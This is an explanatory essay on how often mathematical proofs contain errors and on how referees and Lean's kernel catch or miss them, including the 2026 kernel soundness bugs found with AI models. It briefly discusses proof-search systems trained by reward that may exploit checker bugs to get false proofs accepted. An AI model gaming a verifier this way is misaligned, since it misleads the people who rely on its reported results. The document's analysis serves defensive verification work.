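*Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) provides the closest thing to a measurement of the errors themselves. George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, which summarizes papers after publication. Unlike most reviewers, he read the papers carefully. Lamport counted a paper as erroneous if Bergman had found an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author had believed. He excluded typos and easily corrected mistakes. By this standard, 28 of the 84 papers (a third) contained an error, including 11 (13% of all the papers) that contained an incorrect result.

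These figures are rough. The 84 papers all came from Bergman's own field, ring theory, and even if they had been a random sample, the true share with errors could easily be anywhere from 24% to 44%. Lamport also had to judge what each author believed. When he went through the first 51 reviews again about 25 years later, he reached the same total, but only after deciding not to count one borderline case as an error so that the totals would match. Bergman may also have missed some errors.

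Even an exact figure for the share of published papers with errors would not show how good referees are at catching them, because nobody knows what share of submissions have errors. Suppose that referees pass every correct paper, that journals publish no paper in which a referee finds an error, and that a third of published papers have errors. Referees would then be catching half of the bad papers if half of all submissions had errors, but only a quarter if 40% did.

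### The gap in Wiles's first proof

Refereeing did catch the famous gap in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Greiffenhagen, who draws on Simon Singh's book about the theorem, two referees spent a whole summer on the paper and sent Wiles questions every day. He answered them easily until Nick Katz asked one he couldn't answer. It had looked like a request for more detail but turned out to concern a fundamental flaw.

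Katz had heard Wiles present the proof in a lecture course without noticing the flaw he later caught as a referee. He probably caught it the second time because he was asking about everything he didn't follow, whereas a listener can let a plausible step go by.

Wiles tried small changes first and then larger ones, but Granville says he kept the same overall plan. The repair Wiles found with Richard Taylor uses specially chosen sets of primes, now called Taylor–Wiles primes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* lists these primes as a milestone in the timeline of the 2026 formal proof, so a kernel has now checked an argument of the kind that replaced the faulty one.

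Fukui points out that these circumstances were exceptional. This was the most important result in decades, and the best possible experts read it under worldwide attention. For a typical paper, one person spends eight to ten hours reading it.

### The Kepler conjecture and Flyspeck

Expert referees also spent a long time on Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74%, the density of oranges stacked in the usual pyramid. Hales considered what could surround a single ball in a denser packing, reduced the possibilities to a few thousand types, and used a computer to rule them out. The proof came to about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer files.

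The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of referees. After years of work, they had found no error but gave up on a complete check because they could not verify all the computations. They are usually quoted as reporting that they were "99% certain" of the proof. The journal published the main paper in 2005, along with the referees' caveat.

In 2003, with the review stalled, Hales started Flyspeck, a project to prove the whole theorem formally. His team wrote out the text's argument in a proof assistant and replaced the original programs with computations whose results a proof assistant could check. One large set of inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team finished in August 2014 and published the result in 2017.

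The referees were right that the theorem is true. But Flyspeck followed a version of the proof that Hales had reorganized to make it easier to formalize, so it doesn't verify every sentence of the 1998 manuscript. The referees' 99% figure was also an impression, and nobody could have calculated it. Replacing that impression with a formal proof took about 20 person-years, and few theorems would have justified that much work at the time.

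### The classification of finite simple groups

No single referee could have read the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which about 100 mathematicians wrote in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. A simple group contains no smaller group that one can factor out, except the one whose only operation is doing nothing. Finite groups break down into simple ones roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

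Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but nobody had published a full treatment of one large class, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith dealt with them in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages. For 21 years, mathematicians had been citing a theorem whose proof was incomplete. According to Granville, Aschbacher believed at some times that the classification was complete and at others that it wasn't, but he was always certain that there were minor errors throughout. Some of his colleagues have been rewriting the whole proof. They were part of the way through when Thomas (2015) described the work in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, and they still haven't finished.

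In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the whole classification in Lean, about 43.1 million lines long. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the problems they found in the published articles were minor: typographical errors, errors in tables, and assumptions an author had forgotten to state. But the agents also had to make 34 departures from the published record that the company considered noteworthy.

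The worst problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that the classification relies on. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains what an unbalanced group is, starting with an operation t that undoes itself when repeated. Some operations in the group commute with t, meaning that the result is the same whether they are done before or after t. The group is unbalanced if, for some such t, the operations that commute with t have a normal subgroup with an odd number of elements that doesn't come from such a subgroup of the whole group. One unbalanced group consists of the 2,520 even rearrangements of seven objects, those made with an even number of swaps. If t swaps objects 1 and 2 and also swaps objects 3 and 4, anything that commutes with t keeps objects 5, 6 and 7 among themselves. The three ways of rotating those objects form a normal subgroup of the operations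 that commute with t. The whole group is simple and has an even number of elements, so it has no odd normal subgroup that these rotations could come from.

The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies all unbalanced groups. Its published proof, from 1986, relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. One is PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article also says Axiom worked out the repair with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, and built on work Solomon had done in 1976. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes the repair as an alternative route to the same theorem. The repair required a new result in group theory.

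The published proof contained a false assertion that had stood for 40 years, but the theorem that depended on it was true. The classification was also true, provided that the Lean definitions of the groups on the list are right. The total of 34 noteworthy problems works out to about one per 440 pages. If a third of the 500 articles had contained a serious error, as in Bergman's reviews, there would have been more than 160. The two counts use different definitions, and the agents may have bypassed some faulty passages without recording them. But specialists had also been rereading and using these articles for decades, and that probably accounts for part of the difference.

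### The abc conjecture

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture has been refereed and published, but most specialists still don't accept it. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor, and relates c to the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Their product is 30, and 128 is about 30 to the power 1.43. The conjecture is that for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many such sums have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent.

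Mochizuki posted four papers in 2012, about 500 pages in all, and claimed that they proved the conjecture. The papers relied on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he had developed himself and which had its own language. When specialists asked him to explain it in more familiar terms, he told them to study the theory from the beginning. Vesselin Dimitrov deduced a more usable version of the main result and found counterexamples to it. Mochizuki then slightly weakened one of his claims. Granville notes that long proofs often need small changes, but this change was so small that people wondered whether the new version had counterexamples too.

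In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss Corollary 3.12 in Mochizuki's third paper, a step they could not follow. They came away convinced that the gap was real and that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy". Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory. A journal of his own institute published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor, but a special committee made the decision without him.

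Nobody had formalized the argument by late November 2026, according to Fukui. A presentation by the nonprofit that develops Lean does list inter-universal Teichmüller theory, with Mochizuki's name next to it, among projects that use the software. The presentation marks several other projects as completed, but not this one.

A formal proof of the abc conjecture would settle most of the dispute, since the statement takes only a few lines and both sides agree on what it says. A failed attempt would settle much less, because if Mochizuki's critics got stuck formalizing Corollary 3.12, he could object, as he did in 2018, that they had formalized something else. The work therefore has to come from people who think they understand the step, and their not having finished after 14 years counts against the proof. Length is no longer much of an excuse, since the classification of finite simple groups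 was 30 times as long.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Scholze has also doubted a proof of his own. In 2019 he and Dustin Clausen proved a theorem about what they call liquid vector spaces, on which they wanted to build a new approach to parts of analysis and geometry. He wrote that he had been "almost getting crazy over" the proof that year and still had "some small lingering doubts". He suspected that nobody else had dared to look at the details. Scholze had a Fields Medal, and readers tend not to check technical arguments by authors they trust.

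In December 2020 Peter Scholze challenged people who use proof assistants to check one of his proofs. Johan Commelin led a team that finished in July 2022. The proof needed only minor corrections, and the theorem did not change. According to the Lean presentation, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. The work gave Scholze a simpler proof, a better understanding of his own argument, and grounds for confidence that he had not been able to get from colleagues.

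This was a success for the human author as much as for the machine, because his proof had been essentially right. But he could not be sure of that until somebody checked it, even though he was better placed to judge the proof than any referee.

### Manuscripts that few people will read

Somebody less well known may not find a reader at all. Fukui, the psychiatrist, submitted a 60-page proof that nobody can fill a 3 × 3 magic square with nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the mistake, because claimed proofs of this well-known problem almost always contain one, and advised him to formalize the argument in Lean. Fukui did so with the help of AI agents, and got stuck at the last step. He had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but he needed to know that their values are never square numbers, which doesn't follow. For example, t² + 1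 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 its value is 1, which is a square. The gap is still open, so the proof doesn't establish whether the theorem is true.

AI models can also look for errors without formalizing anything. On 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge released his formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. The draft, which Masullo had written without AI, claimed to prove a more general version of the hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Vakil had planned to wait another year, and that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

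A referee who needed an hour for each page would have taken about six months of full-time work to get through the draft. The models were impressively fast, but their checking was still informal. A reported problem may be a misreading, a gap that the author can fill or a fatal error, and Vakil didn't specify which in the note. If the models had reported no problems, that wouldn't have meant much either, because a proof of this kind started with a low chance of being correct. An author can now get such objections within a day, whereas two referees spent a summer checking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

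### How well theorems survive errors in their proofs

The theorems in these cases held up much better than their proofs. The classification remained true despite a missing case and a false assertion, as did Fermat's Last Theorem despite a fundamental flaw. The same is largely true of older errors that formalization has exposed. While people were translating background material for Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error in a 60-year-old proof, and they soon fixed it, according to a summary quoted by Wheeler (2024), in *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*. In economics, Axiom's software flagged a gap in Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem about when people can agree to disagree. According to *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Aumann stated an assumption but never proved it, and economists taught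 the theorem for decades without noticing.

But these theorems are famous, and famous theorems have support from outside their proofs. People had stacked oranges for centuries without finding a denser arrangement, and group theorists had spent decades searching for simple groups that weren't on the list. If a theorem like that were false, somebody would probably have run into a contradiction. People also have the most reason to repair errors in famous proofs.

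Results in ordinary papers hold up less well. Bergman found serious errors in 28 papers, and in 11 of them, about 40%, he reported that the result itself was wrong. Some of the theorems in the other 17 may also be false, since a reviewer who finds a hole in a proof doesn't always go on to test the theorem. Publication in a leading journal is not much protection either. Daniel Biss published papers on homotopy theory in several leading journals in the early 2000s, including the *Annals*. Nikolai Mnev found a mistake in Proposition 4.5 of the *Annals* paper that invalidated its main result. He told Biss and other experts privately and waited four years before making it public, in case they could fix it. In 2017, another journal retracted one of Biss's 2002 papers and said that most of its results were false.

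False results also spread to work that relies on them. Two of the eight incorrect results in Bergman's first 51 reviews were wrong because they relied on other papers in which he had found errors. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), in 2026 a sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's papers, none of which had a Lean proof. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees watched a doctoral student present a result and realized it could not be true. The student had checked every computation but had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

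## How a machine check can fail

That student could not have made the same mistake with Mathlib, because the kernel has accepted a proof of every theorem in it. But a mistake in the kernel could do more damage than one in a published paper. If a system can prove both a statement P and its negation, it can prove every statement. "P or Q" follows from P for any Q, and Q then follows from "P or Q" and the negation of P. People who look for faults in Lean therefore try to make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement defined so that it should have no proof. Anyone with such a proof can prove any other statement in one more line.

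### What has to be right

A theorem that a kernel has accepted is true only if several other things are in order.

- The logic must be consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that aren't elements of themselves. It would be an element of itself if and only if it wasn't, so any system that allows this set is inconsistent.
- The axioms must be acceptable. Lean's users normally allow three besides its built-in rules. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets people treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which picks an object from any type that has one. Users can add other axioms, including false ones.
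- The kernel's code must apply the rules correctly.
- The compiler that produced the running program must work, and so must the runtime (the supporting code that manages memory and does arithmetic), the operating system and the processor.

Even then, the formal statement may not mean what its author intended.

### Why a system can't vouch for itself

No amount of testing can show that a logic is consistent, because the next proof might end in a contradiction. A proof of consistency would be better, but Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Let S again be such a system. Take the statement G from the explanation of why some theorems have only very long proofs, and remove its limit on length. G then amounts to "G has no proof in S".

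1. If S proved G, it could also go through that proof and confirm that it is one. S would then prove "G has a proof", which is the negation of G. So if S is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
2. Step 1 is simple enough to carry out inside S. So S proves "if S is consistent, then G has no proof", which is the same as "if S is consistent, then G".
3. If S also proved that it was consistent, it would therefore prove G. By step 1 it can't, so S doesn't prove its own consistency.

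Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that it is consistent.

Logicians can instead prove that one system is consistent if another one is. For Lean, the other system is set theory. They translate every type into a set, and every Lean proof into an element of the set for the statement it proves. False becomes the empty set. They then show that each of Lean's rules respects the translation. If the rules led to a proof of False, its translation would be an element of the empty set, so set theory would contain a contradiction too.

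In his October 2026 assessment of whether Lean is reliable, Hales starts with the logic. He values the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". For mathematicians used to set theory, he finds "some reassurance" in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who translated the usual set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The translation back needs extra axioms for inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations.

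The close link between Lean's logic and set theory seems to offer some reassurance, since mathematicians have worked in set theory for a century without finding a contradiction, while far fewer people have studied Lean's logic. But Werner's result is about the rules of the logic, and a kernel's code may not follow them.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The code did go wrong in July 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, repeating this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception. The "disproof" had no declared gaps, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and nanoda,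 a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of False. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported it and released a corrected version the same day (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

The bug involved inductive types, which people define by listing the ways to build their objects. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. A tree could be a label together with a list of smaller trees. That definition is nested, because "tree" appears inside another type, "list". To handle it, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, roughly a special kind of list for trees. Some types have a parameter that none of their objects uses. The auxiliary type omitted such parameters,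 so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for them. Someone could supply an expression that broke the type rules, then use it to derive False.

Ordinary source code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that processes such code checks these expressions and reports an error. Only a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel could trigger it. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura disagrees. An attacker can also edit Lean's compiled files or its memory, so the kernel must be able to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

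Nanoda did check the unused parameter, but an older version accepted Kumar's proof because of an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before the Lean bug came to light. The proof hid an expression that Lean's kernel never checked and that the older nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied the kernel's treatment of inductive types.

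Checking the axioms would not have exposed the bug either. Openwall (2026), a computer security site, describes an exploit that ran at the kernel's strictest setting and listed no axioms.

De Moura does not name any accepted theorem that depended on the bug. Mathematicians working in good faith would be unlikely to trigger it, since they seldom write programs that send malformed definitions to the kernel.

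### The bugs found in August

More bugs followed, most of them found with AI. Patrick Hulin had already discovered one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with the company's internal models. The release notes *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, describe several of the resulting fixes. Hulin's bug allowed a proof of False, as did at least four other faults from that summer, on which Nanoda's record is mixed.

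| Fault | Release with the fix | Did nanoda stop the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel didn't check unused parameters in nested types (the Collatz bug) | 28 July | The current version did, but the older one Kumar used did not |
| The kernel's answer to whether two expressions are equal depended on earlier questions | 21 August | Yes |
| The kernel sometimes misjudged whether an expression was a statement | 21 August | No |
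| A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | 21 August | Yes |

The fault with equal expressions shows how subtle these bugs can be. Lean's equality test never accepts two different things as equal, but it sometimes fails to detect that two things are the same. The kernel stored the pairs it had found equal and linked them into chains, so it could reject "A equals C" at first, then accept it after confirming that A equals B and B equals C. Each acceptance was correct, but an AI agent used the change in result to build a definition whose parts contradicted each other, and derived False from it.

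The overflow was a fault outside Lean's logic. Lean counts how many places in memory refer to each object so that it can reuse the object's space when none do. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, someone could push that count past its maximum, make Lean reuse space that was still needed, and use the resulting memory corruption to prove False. The August release also required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large whole numbers, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

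A fault elsewhere in Lean can also make a proof look checked. The security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a bug in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 putting blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The company stresses that the kernel was not at fault.

### Smaller kernels

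In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) blames Lean's design for the Collatz bug. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the kernels of Lean and Rocq do too much. Both have inductive types built in, and the Collatz bug was in that part of Lean. Several soundness bugs in Rocq came from its built-in handling of recursive functions, which are defined in terms of themselves.

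Isabelle, HOL Light and HOL4 start from a few simple rules, and people derive inductive types and recursive functions from those rules as theorems. A mistake in a derivation only makes the derivation fail. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks, but it only has to be done once. These systems also don't need proof objects. "Theorem" is a protected type in the programming language, and only the kernel's functions, which carry out the inference rules, can create an object of that type.

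According to Paulson, Isabelle has had few soundness bugs, though more than HOL Light and HOL4, and "definitely far fewer than certain other systems", but he gives no counts. Lean's list for 2026 is long partly because people used strong AI models to attack it, and nobody knows how the other systems would have done under the same attack. For readers who care about soundness above all, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or "the ultimate", a proven-correct version of HOL Light called Candle. Kumar, who published the Collatz "disproof", co-wrote Candle.

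The argument for a small kernel is sound, because less code leaves fewer places for bugs. But a small kernel wouldn't have helped with the runtime or GMP faults, and Mathlib's users can't easily move 2.5 million lines to another system.

### Checking the proof a second time

Compiling a Lean file runs any programs the file contains, which can interfere with the kernel while it works. The basic precaution is to export the proof objects to a plain file and check that file in a separate process. This stops Hulin's bug, which only a program running alongside the kernel could exploit. But it did not stop the Collatz exploit, because the exported file still contained the malformed definition.

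Checkers written by other people can also check the exported file. The Lean Kernel Arena runs a shared set of tests on checkers written in C++, Rust, Haskell, C#, Lean and assembly language. Paulson is sceptical of them. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compared proof objects to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too.

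Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all of the first batch of kernel mistakes Selsam found. So independent checkers do stop some false proofs. Paulson could reply that people found these bugs by attacking the kernel, and not because nanoda alerted anyone. He could also point to the August bug, where nanoda accepted the false proof too.

A second checker, like a second human reader, helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each accept 1 in 1,000 false proofs, both will accept one in a million when their faults are unrelated, but 1 in 10,000 when a tenth of the false proofs accepted by one are also accepted by the other. Checkers often share faults because their programmers read the same documentation, copy the same tricks or, as with lean4lean, port the same code. If the logic itself were inconsistent, adding checkers would not help, because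 even flawless ones would accept proofs of false statements.

This calculation also assumes that false proofs turn up by chance. An attacker can look for a bug in each checker separately and write one proof that exploits both bugs, as Kumar's did. A second checker still makes an attack harder, provided that people keep it up to date.

### Checkers that are proved correct

Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, along with a proof that it is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a proof of False if set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz bug. Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about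 100 seconds.

Con-leche is a Lean program, so its results still depend on Lean's compiler and runtime working correctly, and one of the August bugs was in the runtime. To guard against such faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have exactly the same fault as Lean's, so a fault should rarely affect both programs.

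The consistency proof is itself a Lean proof, written by an AI and checked by the official kernel, whose reliability was the original worry. A bug in that kernel would matter only if the consistency proof relied on it, so the reasoning isn't viciously circular. The chance that it does is a reason to run other checkers on the proof too.

### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, explained on his blog Xena what people should ask before they believe a result because "the proof is checked in Lean". His questions, slightly reworded, are:

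1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The question about matching statements needs a human reader who knows the mathematics. A machine can help with the other three.

Compiling a formal proof may require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran them in a sandbox (a sealed-off area of the computer) because unknown code might delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

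The version of Lean also matters. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, on a site written by an AI model, applies Buzzard's questions to 26 of the site's own Lean files. Two no longer compiled under the newest release, although nobody had changed them. An author who wants others to repeat a check should therefore state which version of Lean it used.

Code can compile without proving the theorem. Lean accepts "sorry" in place of a missing proof and only gives a warning. An author might also assume the hard part as an axiom, or redefine the notation so that the statement on the screen isn't the one the kernel checks. A tool called Comparator checks for such tricks. The person checking writes a challenge file with the statement and a "sorry", and the author supplies a solution file. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026) gives an example in which the challenge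 leaves a number called "large" undefined and requires a proof that 37 is less than it. The solution defines "large" as 38 and proves the inequality.

Comparator confirms that the solution proves the statement in the challenge and uses only the permitted axioms. The sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package site, allow only the three standard ones. But according to a copy of Comparator's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, the result is reliable only if the sandbox works, the kernel is correct, and nobody has compiled the solution beforehand. Compiling it could have altered the challenge file.

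A theorem's list of axioms can change without any cheating. Artificial Wasteland found that eight of its theorems kept the same meaning but used the axiom of choice under the newest version of Lean and not under older ones, because the newest version used a different proof of a basic fact.

Since October, Lean has had a command to guard against kernel bugs, `lake check --paranoid`. It exports a project and checks it with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and with a version of the official kernel designed to stop if its memory becomes corrupted. To pass, an exploit would have to work on all of them.

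Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet run all these tests on many of the papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October. He had no reason to think any would fail.

### Proofs found by search

People who formalize a proof by hand usually understand why the theorem should hold, and the kernel catches their mistakes. An automated search generates many candidates and keeps whatever the kernel accepts. If the kernel has a bug, the search may return an invalid proof that the kernel wrongly accepts.

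If a bug lets through one wrong proof in a billion, someone who submits a thousand wrong drafts has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting one accepted, while a search that tries a billion wrong candidates has a 63% chance. If the statement is false, any proof the checker accepts exploits the bug. The risk is higher still if the system learns from its successes, as in reinforcement learning, where developers reward it for accepted proofs. De Moura expects such systems to "exploit every shortcut", which they can do without intending to deceive.

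The release notes *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, make a similar distinction. They describe the three August faults in the table as a concern for people checking proofs from untrusted sources, but not for those who only compile their own code. The official kernel is therefore good enough for most mathematicians' own work. An AI's proof of something surprising is worth exporting and running through every available checker.

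### Comparing machines with referees

George Bergman found errors in a third of the 84 papers he reviewed, and false results in 13%. The accounts of the 2026 bugs include no comparable study of formal proofs, but they also don't mention any accepted theorem being overturned. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems. If none of them is false and each counts as an independent trial, the usual statistical rule puts the failure rate below about 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence.

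That figure is only a rough guide. Most theorems in Mathlib are small compared with a research paper, many of them rely on one another, and a false one might have gone unnoticed. They also come mostly from people acting in good faith. The rate would be very different for hostile authors, since anyone who knew about the Collatz bug before 28 July could have made the official kernel accept any statement. For honest work, though, the gap between 13% and 1 in 100,000 is so wide that a large error in either number would not reverse the comparison.

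Machines and referees also miss different mistakes. Harrison (2015), in *Formalization of Mathematics for Fun and Profit*, quotes J. E. Littlewood on a paper he published with Cyril Offord. A plus sign went missing, which turned a sum into a product, and they based the next part of the argument on the false formula. Kernels are very good at catching this kind of slip. The mistakes they miss are ones hardly anybody would make by accident.

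When someone finds a bug in a kernel, its developers can fix it and recheck every old proof. Editors can't correct referees in the same way. When Voevodsky discovered that readers had trusted his false lemma because it looked familiar, nobody could rid those readers of that weakness and have them recheck 50 years of papers.

But rechecking gets harder as proofs grow. De Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers won't work for the libraries of more than a billion lines that people are now proposing. Hales mentions a project, launched in September 2026, whose founder, Jared Lichtman, asks people to imagine the next trillion lines. At con-leche's speed on Mathlib, checking a trillion lines would take about 15 months.

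## Whether the formal text says what was meant

A formal proof establishes only the formal statement it ends in, no matter how many checkers accept it. Buzzard gives an example on Xena, using a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still looks right, and Lean compiles it. It needed the condition that a, b and c are positive.

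This mistake would probably not last long. Nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug, so somebody would get stuck and notice the zeros. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are harder to notice. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, by Simon DeDeo and Eamon Duede, gives the example of an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity in Isabelle, in which no number satisfied the definition of "prime". The formal theorem was about all primes, so it was true simply because there weren't any. With that definition, Isabelle would also have accepted a proof that all primes are equal to 6.

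A formal proof can also establish the intended theorem by a different argument from the one on paper. The kernel has then verified the theorem, but not the written proof that people will read.

### The regress argument

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) argues that no tool can ever check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, an argument adapted from the philosopher James Fetzer.

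1. Somebody wants a mechanical check that a formal statement S matches an informal question Q.
2. A program can compare S only with another formal text, so somebody has to write Q in the formal language. Call the result S′.
3. The program can now compare S with S′. But whether S′ matches Q is the same question that came up in step 1 about S.

However often people repeat this, they say, it ends in "an unaided human judgement" that some formal text means some informal thing.

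Nobody can prove mechanically that a formal statement matches what was meant, but the same problem arises in ordinary mathematical writing. A reader who wonders whether an author means the usual thing by "group" can ask for a definition, then wonder about the words in the definition. Mathematicians can still find out whether they mean the same thing by using the word with each other, because if they don't, their results soon conflict. People can test formal statements in much the same way, which helps them judge whether the statements say what was meant.

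Shared definitions are one safeguard. A corrected version of Buzzard's statement needs only the natural numbers, addition, powers and order, which all come from Lean's core library or from Mathlib. Thousands of theorems in Mathlib depend on these definitions, so if one were wrong, people would have found familiar facts that they couldn't prove. A definition written for a single theorem hasn't been tested in this way. Kallel and El Louadi counted 218 such definitions in the formal statements that OpenAI released with ten results in August 2026.

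People can also test a definition on cases where they already know the answer. Any good definition of "prime" makes 2, 3 and 5 prime but not 4, and a kernel can confirm this instantly. The faulty Isabelle definition would have failed on the number 2. DeDeo and Duede quote Sidharth Hariharan, a leader of a project to formalize a sphere-packing theorem, who says that such stress-testing is "certainly not foolproof". He adds that clever tests and careful design together usually catch the bugs.

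The S′ in the regress argument is also useful if its author hasn't seen S. If a machine proves that S and S′ are equivalent, either both are right or both are wrong in equivalent ways. As with two checkers, this helps most when the two authors' mistakes are unrelated, because different mistakes would usually produce statements that nobody could prove equivalent.

But a proof that S and S′ are equivalent is evidence of a match only if it doesn't rely on the theorem itself. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so once somebody has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a short proof shows that it is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. Comparing the definitions is usually better, for instance by proving that two definitions of "prime" apply to the same numbers.

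This evidence, like all evidence about meaning, leaves room for doubt, so the regress argument is right that no one can be certain a formal statement says what was meant. But the argument doesn't show how often formal statements are wrong or how hard the mistakes are to find.

### The order of quantifiers in Flyspeck

Kallel and El Louadi's main historical example is Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, give every ball a radius of 1 and describe a packing V by the centres of its balls. Their formal statement then amounts to this: for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres less than r away from the origin is at most

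πr³/√18 + cr².

A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the bound on the number of balls by r³ bounds the density of the packing at π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term allows for effects at the edge of the container. As the container grows, this term approaches zero, leaving π/√18, the density of about 74% in the Kepler conjecture.

"For every packing there is a c" allows each packing its own c. This is weaker than saying that one c works for all packings, just as "everybody has a mother" is weaker than "somebody is everybody's mother". Kallel and El Louadi write that the intended statement needs a single c, and they call Flyspeck the clearest documented case of a misplaced quantifier. They cite Scharf (2017), *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*.

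Scharf's paper doesn't support them. She writes that the bound Hales proved implies the Kepler conjecture, which is about the density of each packing as the container grows. For that purpose c can depend on the packing. Hales and his colleagues had also been open about it, writing in 2015 that their proof would give one constant for all packings but that they had formalized only "the weaker statement".

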